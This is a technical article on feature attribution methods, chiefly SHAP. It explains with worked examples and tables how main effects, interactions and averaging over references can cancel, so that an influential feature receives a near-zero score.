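# How opposite-sign effects cancel and make important features look irrelevant in attribution scores

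## What does an attribution score measure, and what would a zero mean?

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine learning model's output by dividing that output among the model's inputs. The model may be a credit scorer, a medical risk calculator or a language model, but here it is treated as a function $f$ that takes a list of values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number, such as a probability. The values are the features, such as age, income, the hour of the day or a word in a sentence. An attribution score measures how much one feature contributed to one output. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it.

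Raising and lowering are comparisons, so an attribution needs a reference: the input, or the distribution of inputs, that serves as the standard of comparison. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, are strict about this. To ask how far each feature is responsible for an output makes no sense, they write, until one has specified what the input should be instead. The reference is often the data set as a whole, which makes the model's average output the starting point. It can also be a neutral input, such as an empty string or a black image. Many methods then require the scores to add up. With $\phi_0$ for the reference output and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$,

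$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d .$$

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a typical case in which a model uses five features to predict loan default. The model returned 0.28 for one rejected applicant, against an average of 0.14. The number of recently opened accounts was credited with 0.10 of that difference, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income were each credited with 0.00. The zero for credit score does not establish that the applicant's credit score made no difference to the model.

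An attribution of this kind is local, meaning that it explains one prediction. Which features matter to the model overall is a separate, global question. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) addresses both, using among other data a mortality study with 14,407 people and 79 features. In that study, a local question is why the model assigns a high risk of death to a particular person, and a global question is which features weigh most across everybody. The paper builds its global answers out of many local ones. The usual importance ranking is also built this way, by averaging the absolute values of the local scores, so any distortion in those scores carries over into the ranking.

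### From slopes to Shapley values

The simplest local score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the slope of the output as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. It describes an infinitesimal change at one input. The output can be flat there and steep a little further away, which is one reason to use integrated gradients. This method averages the slope along a straight path from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the change in the feature.

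A different approach removes features instead of nudging them. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removal needs a stand-in, and the interventional value function provides one. Keep the features in some set $S$ at their actual values, draw all the others from the data without regard to the kept ones, and take the average output:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

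Here $x_S$ stands for the kept values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the randomly drawn rest. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when no features are kept ($S = \emptyset$) and the prediction $f(x)$ when all are kept. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes the value by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$.

A feature's marginal contribution generally depends on which features are already in the set. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had dealt with the same difficulty in the early 1950s, when he looked for a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A player's value, as Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it, measures the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Put features in place of players and the formula is

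$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose the features are added one at a time, with every order equally likely. The weight on a set is the probability that exactly those features come before feature $i$, so the weighted sum is the average change in the value when feature $i$ is added. Feature $i$ is equally likely to have any number of features before it, from 0 to $d-1$, so each set size gets a total weight of $1/d$, split equally among the sets of that size. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature sets has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3. The weights are all positive and sum to one.

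SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies this formula to a model's predictions, so a SHAP value is a Shapley value for a prediction. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so software often estimates the average from a sample of feature orders. Lundberg and colleagues also found a fast exact algorithm for models made of decision trees.

### Main effects and interactions

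A function of two features is enough to show what goes into a SHAP value. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2 .$$

Suppose the two features are independent and each averages zero in the data. Averaging the output over feature 2 then leaves $x_1$, which is the main effect of feature 1, the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. Likewise, the main effect of feature 2 is $x_2$. The remaining term, $2x_1x_2$, is the interaction. It can't be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, because the effect of raising $x_1$ depends on the value of $x_2$.

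Hiabu and colleagues prove that the interventional SHAP value splits every interaction equally among the features that take part in it. A feature's score is its main effect, plus half of each pairwise interaction, plus a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. In the example,

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 .$$

The two terms can differ in sign, and the score is only their total. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that giving each feature a single number loses the distinction between main effect and interaction within each local explanation.

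### The dummy property and its missing converse

If a model does not depend on feature $i$, adding $i$ to a set never changes the interventional value function's output. Every marginal contribution is then zero, so the feature's score, which is their average, is also zero. This is called the dummy or null-player property.

The property depends on the choice of value function. The conditional, or observational, version draws the missing features only from cases that match the kept values. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are binary and always equal in the data. Learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the conditional average changes, and feature 2 receives a score of $x_1/2 - 1/4$ although it does not occur in the formula. Merrick and Taly give a similar example of a hiring model that recommends every male applicant and nobody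 else. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional version gives 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, while the interventional version gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting ability.

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using conditional expectations, with the interventional average as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the right concept. Their argument is causal only in the sense that it treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. It leaves open what causes what in the world that the data describe. Their case is persuasive for judging whether a model depends on a feature, because a conditional score can be nonzero for a feature that the function doesn't use, so a nonzero score is not evidence of dependence. The conditional version instead measures what a feature's value reveals statistically.

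An irrelevant feature gets a zero score, but even with the interventional version, a zero score does not imply irrelevance, because a weighted sum can be zero when its terms are not (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026, *Null importance*). For example, take the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, -1)$, where the average output is 0 and the prediction is $-2$. If feature 1 is added first, it moves the value from 0 to 1, contributing $+1$. If feature 2 is added first, it moves the value to $-1$, and feature 1 then moves it to $-2$, contributing $-1$. The two orders have equal weight, so $\phi_1 = 0$ and feature 2 receives all of the $-2$. Yet changing $x_1$ from 1 to $-1$, with $x_2$ fixed, would return the output to 0, removing the entire deviation that the attribution was supposed to explain.

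An attribution score can be zero even when a feature matters, because positive and negative marginal contributions can cancel. If marginal contributions could never be negative, a weighted sum of zero with positive weights would mean that every contribution was zero. This is the case when $v(S)$ measures the best predictive accuracy that anyone could reach with the features in $S$, since an extra feature cannot lower it. But as Raskutti and colleagues point out, a model's average output may rise or fall when one more feature takes its actual value. They also caution that, although possible cancellation limits what a zero can prove, the work on causal Shapley values they reviewed had not established that cancellation is frequent in applications.

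### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

Much of the confusion about zero scores comes from using one word for three conditions.

A feature may be irrelevant because the function never depends on it. For Raskutti and colleagues, this means that the largest difference in output between any two inputs that differ only in feature $i$ is zero. Whether a feature is irrelevant can depend on which inputs are considered. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, say that a feature can be discarded over a given set of inputs if the other features always determine the output within that set. For example, if $f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, either feature can be discarded because the other determines the output, even though the formula depends on both.

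A feature may also be irrelevant at one particular input, meaning that changing it while holding the other features fixed doesn't change the output. For example, a smoke alarm with a dead battery doesn't respond to smoke, though it would with a working battery. A zero gradient is a weaker condition. The function $x^2$ has slope zero at $x = 0$, but any change in $x$ raises the output.

Finally, a feature's credit may net to zero, which is all that $\phi_i = 0$ states.

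If the function never depends on a feature, the feature has no effect at any input and its interventional SHAP value is zero everywhere. At a single input, however, a feature can have an effect and a SHAP value of zero, or no effect and a nonzero value, as three inputs to the same two-feature function show.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output as $x_1$ goes from 1 to 0 | Gradient in $x_1$ | SHAP value $\phi_1$ |
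|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 4 to 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $(1, -0.5)$ | −0.5 to −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(1, -1)$ | −2 to −1 | −1 | 0 |

At $(1, -0.5)$ the terms in $x_1$ drop out of the formula, so changing feature 1 cannot affect the output, yet the feature has a score of 0.5. At $(1, -1)$ the feature does affect the output but has a score of zero. Such discrepancies can also arise with other numbers, because a gradient measures the feature's effect with $x_2$ at its actual value, while a SHAP value mixes that effect with the average effect when $x_2$ varies as it does in the data. These two effects can differ in size or direction. A feature is "causally important" if changing it changes the output, either at some input or at the input in question.

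### Measuring cancellation, and where it can occur

The size of a cancellation is easy to express. If a score is the sum of terms $c_1, c_2, \dots$, its cancellation ratio is

$$1 - \frac{|c_1 + c_2 + \dots|}{|c_1| + |c_2| + \dots}.$$

Terms of $+3$ and $-2$ have a net total of 1 and a gross total of 5, so the ratio is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. For $+3$ and $+2$ it is 0, and for $+3$ and $-3$ it is 1. The ratio is undefined when every term is zero, as happens with a feature the function never depends on. It also doesn't reflect the size of the terms, since $+0.003$ and $-0.002$ give 0.8 as well. A high ratio therefore deserves attention only if the gross total is large enough to matter.

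The cancellation ratio also depends on how the sum is split into terms. At $(1, -0.5)$ in the table, the score of 0.5 is the sum of a main effect of 1 and an interaction share of $-0.5$, which gives a ratio of 2/3. If we instead split the score by the order in which features are added, it is the average of the marginal contributions 1 and 0, and the ratio is 0. A cancellation ratio is therefore meaningless unless its terms are specified.

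The term "cancellation ratio" has an older and different use in research on training data. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) attributes predictions to training examples instead of features. Its cancellation ratio adds up the sizes of the examples' gradients, scaled by the learning rate, and divides the total by the distance the model's weights moved during training. This ratio has no upper limit, and in a small news classifier it was 16,789 for the bias parameters and 2,555 for the other weights. Both ratios compare a gross quantity with a net one, but their values are not comparable.

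Terms of opposite sign can cancel at several stages. The Shapley formula sums over sets of features, as in the example. It also sums over references, because a score relative to a whole data set equals the average of the scores relative to each reference input, as Merrick and Taly prove. Analysts then average over instances to summarise a model's behaviour on many inputs. With language models, they often add up scores over tokens (words or word fragments) and over prompts. Taking absolute values prevents cancellation only in later sums. Mean absolute SHAP drops the signs before the average over instances but after the sums over sets and references, so it does not restore contributions that have already cancelled within a prediction.

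## How can a feature's own effect and its interaction cancel within one prediction?

A feature can raise the output on its own and lower it in combination with another feature. If the two effects have matching sizes, the feature's SHAP value is zero. The two-feature function from the previous section is an example. Call it $m$:

$$m(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2 .$$

At $(1, -1)$, with independent features that average zero, feature 1 contributes $+1$ when it is added first and $-1$ when it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature 2 contributes $-1$ when it is added first and $-3$ when it is added second, so its SHAP value is $-2$, which is the whole prediction.

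Both of feature 1's contributions are correct. The $+1$ is its effect when $x_2$ varies as it does in the data, and the $-1$ is its effect when $x_2$ has its actual value. Setting $x_2 = -1$ in the formula gives

$$m(x_1, -1) = -1 - x_1 ,$$

so for this input the output falls one for one as $x_1$ rises. The SHAP value averages a rise that holds for typical values of $x_2$ with a fall that holds for this one, and the average describes neither.

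The function $2x_2$, which does not contain $x_1$, gets the same SHAP explanation as $m$ at $(1, -1)$. Both functions return $-2$ there, have an average output of 0, and have SHAP values of 0 and $-2$. Yet feature 1 is irrelevant to $2x_2$ and can change the output of $m$ by any amount. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, make the general point that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of main effects or of complex interactions.

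### Splitting the score into components

The interventional value function $v$ also yields the main effects and the interaction, by subtraction:

$$m_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad m_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The main effect $m_1$ is the change from the average output when feature 1 alone takes its actual value. The interaction $m_{12}$ is what remains of the prediction after subtracting the average output and both main effects.

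*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with made-up numbers. The average output is 5, keeping only feature 1 gives 10, keeping only feature 2 gives 3, and keeping both gives 12. The main effects are therefore $+5$ and $-2$. Without an interaction the prediction would be $5 + 5 - 2 = 8$, but it is 12, so the interaction is $+4$. The paper uses these numbers to explain the subtraction, but they also produce a complete cancellation, because each feature gets half of the interaction and feature 2 therefore scores $-2 + 2 = 0$.

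Subtraction determines the main effects and interactions uniquely. The model's formula alone does not, because one can always add something to a main effect and subtract it from an interaction. Hiabu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring that the components of any set of features, together with those of all its subsets, add up to the value function for that set. Only one decomposition meets this requirement. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that when the features are independent, it coincides with functional ANOVA, a standard statistical decomposition whose components are uncorrelated with one another. Components that are uncorrelated across the whole data set can still have opposite signs at a particular input. In $m$, feature 1's main effect $x_1$ and its interaction share $x_1x_2$ have opposite signs whenever $x_2$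 is negative and $x_1$ is not zero.

For any number of features, the equal division of interactions described earlier gives feature $i$ the SHAP value

$$\phi_i = m_i + \frac12\sum_{j} m_{ij} + \frac13\sum_{j<k} m_{ijk} + \dots + \frac1d\, m_{1 \dots d} .$$

The fractions follow from the random order in which features join. An interaction among three features enters the value function only when the last of the three joins, so all of it counts towards that feature's marginal contribution. Each of the three is equally likely to join last, so each receives a third on average. By the same reasoning, each feature receives half of an interaction between two features and $1/k$ of an interaction among $k$ features.

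The argument does not depend on how the missing features are averaged. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the formula for every value function that equals the prediction when all features are kept and depends only on the values of the kept features when some are missing. They trace the formula to Michel Grabisch's 1997 work in game theory. They also observe that a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions with different signs, so cancellation does not require a main effect.

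*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses the same equal division with the conditional value function. Switching to this version does not prevent cancellation and can even cause it. Suppose the function is $x_1 + x_2$ and the features are jointly normal, with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.5. At $(0.4, 2)$, the interventional score of feature 1 is 0.4. Its conditional main effect is 0.6, because when $x_1$ is 0.4, the expected value of $x_2$ is 0.2. The overlap between the two features appears as an interaction of $-1.2$. Feature 1 receives half of this, $-0.6$, which cancels its main effect and makes its score zero, even though the function has no interaction term.

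Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if no model in the class has interactions in the conditional sense. For interventional SHAP values, Bordt and von Luxburg show that this cancellation cannot occur in a model with no interactions in its formula, even when its features are correlated, because each SHAP value equals the feature's main effect.

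### The same cancellation with correlated features

Hiabu and colleagues introduce the problem using the same function $m$ and the input $(1, -0.7)$. Each feature has a mean of zero and a variance of one, but the features have a correlation of 0.3.

The correlation raises the average of $X_1X_2$ from 0 to 0.3, so the average output of $m$ becomes 0.6. The correlation does not affect $v(\{1\})$ or $v(\{2\})$, because the interventional value function does not account for it.

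| | $(1, -1)$, independent | $(1, -0.7)$, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feature 1 kept, $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 kept, $v(\{2\})$ | −1 | −0.7 |
| Prediction, $v(\{1,2\})$ | −2 | −1.1 |
| Main effect of feature 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Half the interaction | −1 | −0.4 |
| SHAP value of feature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value of feature 2 | −2 | −1.7 |

The main effect of feature 1 is $x_1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and the interaction is $2x_1x_2 + 0.6 = -0.8$. Half of the interaction, $-0.4$, cancels the main effect. Hiabu and colleagues call the resulting zero "quite misleading", since $x_1$ clearly affects the output. With $x_2$ fixed at $-0.7$, each unit added to $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.4.

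One cannot read the components directly from the formula. The term $x_1$ equals 1 at this input, but its main effect is only 0.4, because keeping $x_1 = 1$ raises the average output from 0.6 to 1.

### When does the score cancel?

With two features, the score of feature 1 is $m_1 + \tfrac12 m_{12}$. It is zero when

$$m_{12} = -2m_1 .$$

The interaction must have the opposite sign to the main effect and twice its size. Adding feature 1 when feature 2 is already present then changes the value by $m_1 + m_{12} = -m_1$, the opposite of the change it makes on its own.

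Feature 1's score reaches zero only when feature 2 reverses its effect without changing the effect's size. An interaction that only weakens the effect is not enough. If the interaction is $-m_1$, feature 1 has no effect once feature 2 is in place, but its score is still $\tfrac12 m_1$. In the two-feature case, then, a cancelled score indicates that the feature's effect reverses, which an analyst would usually want to know.

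For $m$ with independent, mean-zero features, the score factorises:

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 = x_1(1 + x_2).$$

The score is zero on two lines. On the line $x_1 = 0$, the feature is at its average, so its main effect and its interaction share are both zero and nothing cancels. On the line $x_2 = -1$, the two terms are $x_1$ and $-x_1$, which cancel for every value of $x_1$. These terms can be arbitrarily large. At $(10, -1)$ they are $+10$ and $-10$, and the score is still zero, as it is at $(1, -1)$.

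The main effect of feature 2 does not contribute to this cancellation. Liu and colleagues also consider the function $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, which is $m$ without the separate $x_2$ term, and feature 1 has the same SHAP value in both. They object that the score "down-weights the interaction" by counting only half of it. Because of this halving, the score and the actual effect are zero at different values of $x_2$. With $x_2$ fixed, the slope of $m$ in $x_1$ is $1 + 2x_2$, which is zero at $x_2 = -0.5$, while the score is zero at $x_2 = -1$.

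With a correlation of 0.3, the score is $x_1(1 + x_2) - 0.3$, so the line of zero scores becomes the curve $x_1(1 + x_2) = 0.3$. The curve passes through $(1, -0.7)$ and $(2, -0.85)$. At the second point, the main effect is 1.4 and the interaction share is $-1.4$. At one point on the curve, $(0.6, -0.5)$, both terms and the slope are zero, so the zero score happens to describe the feature's local effect fairly.

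With more features, the same score of zero can conceal a larger effect. Suppose feature 1 has a main effect and takes part in a single interaction among $k$ features. Its share is $1/k$, so the interaction must be $-k$ times the main effect to cancel it. With all the other features in place, feature 1 then changes the value by $m_1 - km_1 = -(k-1)m_1$. An example with $k = 3$ is

$$x_1 + 3x_1x_2x_3$$

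at $(1, 1, -1)$, again with independent features that average zero. Feature 1 contributes $+1$ unless it arrives last, in which case it contributes $-2$. It arrives last a third of the time, so its average contribution is zero. Yet moving $x_1$ from 1 to 0 changes the output from $-2$ to 0, a change twice the size of the main effect. Interactions among many features get little weight in each feature's score, and by the time one of them is large enough to cancel a main effect, it dominates what the feature does at that input.

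### Exact zeros are rare, near-zeros are not

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary continuously, an input drawn at random has probability zero of landing exactly on the line $x_2 = -1$, because a line has no area. The same holds for a broad class of smooth models, those built from real-analytic functions. A real-analytic function equals its own power series around every point, as polynomials and exponentials do. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) proves that such a function, on a connected open domain, is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A neural network built from real-analytic functions is itself real-analytic, and so is its SHAP value when the missing features come from a finite sample, because the score is then a finite weighted sum of the network's outputs. Unless the score is zero everywhere, it is therefore exactly zero only on a set of inputs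 with no volume.

The theorem does not cover models with steps. Consider a decision tree that uses only the signs of the two inputs, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and returns $s_1 + s_2 + 2s_1s_2$. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the SHAP value of feature 1 is $s_1(1 + s_2)$, which is exactly zero whenever $x_2$ is negative, or for half of the data. For those inputs, switching the sign of $x_1$ still moves the output between $-2$ and 0. Binary features in a smooth model behave the same way, because many cases can share the same input values.

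Even in smooth models, a score close to zero is enough to mislead people, because nobody reading a ranking distinguishes 0.00 from 0.01. Such scores fill a band around the line where the score is exactly zero. For $m$ with independent features, the cancellation ratio of the main effect and the interaction share depends only on $x_2$. It exceeds 0.9, meaning that less than a tenth of the gross total remains in the score, when $x_2$ is between about $-1.22$ and $-0.82$. If $x_2$ is standard normal, just under 10% of inputs are in that band. The slope in $x_1$ there runs from about $-1.44$ to $-0.64$, so feature 1 has a clear effect at all of these inputs.

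A cut-off on the score gives a differently shaped band. The score is smaller than 0.1 in size for $x_2$ between $-1.1$ and $-0.9$ when $x_1 = 1$, but only between $-1.05$ and $-0.95$ when $x_1 = 2$. As $x_1$ approaches zero, the band widens until it includes every value of $x_2$, because the score is then small simply because $x_1$ is near its average. These cases can't be distinguished from cancellation by the score alone.

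The same geometry appears in causal inference. Some algorithms use correlations to infer which variables influence which, assuming that influences along different paths do not cancel. If $X_1$ affects $X_3$ directly with strength $a_{13}$, and also through $X_2$ with strength $a_{12}a_{23}$, the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ in the simplest model is $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$, which can be zero even when all three strengths are nonzero. The main justification for ignoring such cases was that they have measure zero. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) showed that this justification is weak, because with finite data a near-cancellation is as harmful as an exact one. The set of near-cancellations can be "surprisingly large", even for sparse networks of 10 variables and a correlation threshold of only 0.01. Each possible cancellation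 adds a curved surface to the space of models, and the near-cancellations include all the models close to any of these surfaces.

Their volumes are for models with randomly drawn coefficients, so the reasoning applies to the inputs of one fixed model but the figures do not. Each feature has its own zero surface, and software that estimates SHAP values from a sample adds an error that thickens that surface.

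How many real predictions fall inside such bands depends on how strong the model's interactions are. Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction strength for four kinds of classifier on four data sets, using the average number of features per component, weighted by each component's absolute size. An additive model had no interactions by construction, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, had a great deal of interaction but tended to be less accurate. Large interactions are therefore fairly common in ordinary classifiers, but it remains unclear how often they have the sign and size to cancel a main effect.

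### Would a plot of all the instances reveal the effect?

SHAP users rarely look at one prediction alone, and for $m$ with independent features, a plot of $\phi_1$ against $x_1$ for the whole data set would show that feature 1 matters. Among inputs with $x_1 = 1$, $\phi_1$ is 2 where $x_2 = 1$, 0 where $x_2 = -1$ and $-1$ where $x_2 = -2$. This vertical spread at a single value of $x_1$ reveals the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg show such a spread for age in a nearest-neighbour classifier of income. As they separate out interactions of higher and higher order, the points move closer to a single curve.

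Hiabu and colleagues anticipate this reply and give two answers. One is that the plot does not change the misleading local value. Someone given an explanation of a single decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, still reads that feature 1 contributed nothing. This answer seems decisive for local explanations. To correct the explanation at $(1, -0.7)$, one would have to report the $0.4$ and the $-0.4$ separately, as SHAP interaction values do.

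Hiabu and colleagues also answer that the plotted interventional SHAP values depend on what the model predicts for combinations of features that never occur in the data, because the value function mixes kept values with randomly drawn ones. Two models can therefore agree on every realistic input and still have different SHAP values there. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, for instance, a model that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_2$ make the same predictions, but SHAP gives all the credit to feature 1 in the first model and to feature 2 in the second. Hiabu and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this dependence to hide a model's use of protected features such as race, and add that explanations that stay within the data don't solve the problem, because they can credit a feature that the model does not use.

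They conclude that, when features are correlated, a local explanation has to specify all the interactions to be meaningful. How much this weakens the plot depends on what the analyst wants to know. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different functions, so scores that distinguish them are useful to an analyst who wants to know which inputs a model uses. An analyst who cares only about predictions for realistic cases has more reason to call the difference arbitrary. For either analyst, a wide spread in a feature's scores is good evidence that the model depends on it, but a flat plot is weaker evidence that it does not, because the flatness may come from the model's behaviour on inputs that will never occur in practice.

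## Does the cancellation depend on what the prediction is compared with?

Feature 1 of $m$ scored zero at $(1, -1)$ in a comparison with the average over the data. Now compare the same prediction with one other input, $r = (r_1, r_2)$, so that any feature outside the kept set takes its value from $r$. Feature 1 contributes $(1 - r_1)(1 + 2r_2)$ if it joins first and $-(1 - r_1)$ if it joins second. Its score is the average of the two:

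$$\phi_1(r) = (1 - r_1)\,r_2 .$$

Suppose each feature in the data is $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability. There are then four equally common references.

| Reference $(r_1, r_2)$ | Output at the reference | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| $(1, -1)$ | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | −2 |

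The reference $(-1, -1)$ differs from the explained input only in feature 1, so feature 1 receives the whole difference of $-2$. Against $(-1, 1)$, it scores $+2$. The other two references have the same value of feature 1 as the explained input, so feature 1 scores zero against them. The four scores average to zero. With independent standard normal features the average is also zero, although the typical size of a single-reference score is about 0.93.

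### A SHAP value is an average of comparisons

Merrick and Taly call the comparison with one input a single-reference game, and they show that a SHAP value is the average of the scores from such games. This follows because the interventional value function is an average over references and the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of that function's values, so we can average over either references or orders first. Averaging over references first gives the $+1$ and $-1$ of the previous section, which cancel across the two orders to give a score of zero. Averaging over orders first gives 0, 0, 2 and $-2$, which cancel across references to give the same score.

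Merrick and Taly found this pattern in a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from five features. For a prediction of 210 rentals, temperature scored 47 and the hour of the day only 3. But when the prediction was compared with one reference at a time, the hour had the largest absolute score in over 60% of the comparisons.

This spread also makes the average hard to estimate. With 100 randomly chosen references, the hour scored $-10$, with a 95% confidence interval from $-36$ to 15, which implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals among the single-reference scores. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. The official version of KernelSHAP, a common SHAP estimator, warns users who supply more than 100 references, so many analysts probably use samples too small to tell whether such a score is positive or negative.

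Effects can cancel across references even in a model without interactions. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value equals its main effect, which is itself an average over references. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example $x_1 - x_2^2$ at $(16, 4)$. If $x_2$ is uniform between 2 and 5 in the data, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and feature 2 scores $13 - 16 = -3$. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the score is $+12$. If the range is 2 to about 5.7, the score is zero. The slope in $x_2$ at this input is $-8$ in all three cases.

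Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with a zero of this kind. They argue that in a sum of two features, a feature at its mean does not contribute to the output's deviation from the mean. This correctly explains the deviation, but it leaves open what would happen if the feature changed.

### Reporting the spread or grouping the references

Merrick and Taly recommend checking the variance and interquartile range of the single-reference scores before relying on their mean. They also propose grouping references that yield similar scores and reporting an average for each group. They tried this on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, for a highly educated person whose prediction was surprisingly low.

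| References | Share of data | Average prediction | Education | Capital gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | 0.01 |

Education raises this person's prediction relative to group 4 and lowers it relative to groups 1, 3 and 5. Weighted by group size, the positive part is about 0.022 and the negative part about $-0.028$, which gives a cancellation ratio of roughly 0.9. Capital gain also has a small overall score, but very little of its effect cancels. The effect is diluted because capital gain matters greatly against 4.4% of the references and hardly at all against the rest.

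Dilution may also explain the three zeros in the opening loan example. Merrick and Taly assumed that the lender accepts 15% of applications. When they recomputed the attribution scores relative to accepted applications only, the scores for credit score and income rose to 0.02, and the score for debt-to-income ratio rose to 0.03. A score of 0.02 against 15% of the references and zero against the rest averages 0.003, which rounds to 0.00 even without any contribution of the opposite sign.

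An analyst can also choose the comparison group in advance. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a neural network's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. Age and sex had large scores when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with older men instead, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They point out that an epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare such a man with the general population.

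The extreme version of this approach uses a single reference. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), for example, pairs each case with one comparable case. Effects then can't cancel across references, but they can still cancel across orders. At $(1, -1)$, relative to $(0, 0)$, feature 1 of $m$ still contributes $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the order, so it still scores zero.

### Drawing the missing features conditionally

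The observational value function changes the reference as features join, because the missing features have to match the kept ones. In the previous section, correlation alone made a feature's main effect and interaction share cancel under this version. It can also make the main effect itself zero. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2 ,$$

where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Someone who learns $x_1$ expects $x_2$ to be $0.5x_1$, so the expected output is

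$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] = x_1 - 2(0.5x_1) = 0 .$$

Learning $x_1$ alone never changes the expected output, although raising $x_1$ by one always raises the actual output by one. The model has no interaction between the features. But $x_1$ predicts the value of the other feature, and the effects of the two features cancel, just as a direct influence can cancel an indirect one in the causal networks of the previous section.

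Feature 1 can still receive credit when it is added second. Its observational score is $\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac14 x_2$, compared with an interventional score of $x_1$. At $(1, 2)$, the observational score is zero.

| At $(1, 2)$ | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| No features kept | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 kept | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 kept | −4 | −3 |
| Both kept | −3 | −3 |
| SHAP value of feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
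| SHAP value of feature 2 | −4 | −3 |

Someone who knows that $x_2 = 2$ already expects $x_1$ to be 1, so learning $x_1$ adds nothing. Both observational contributions of feature 1 are zero. The cancellation happens inside the conditional averages, before the Shapley formula combines them, so inspecting every marginal contribution would not reveal it.

A suppressor variable is a predictor that has no association with the target but improves predictions. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe one measurement containing a signal plus noise and another containing only the noise. The second is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal. In their more general version, with correlated Gaussian noise, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor a nonzero weight, but the classifier's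 expected output given the suppressor alone is constant. Interventional SHAP gives the suppressor a nonzero score, and observational SHAP generally does too.

Wilming and colleagues count these nonzero scores as errors because they define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. But if importance means that changing the feature changes the output, the nonzero scores are correct and a score of zero would be misleading.

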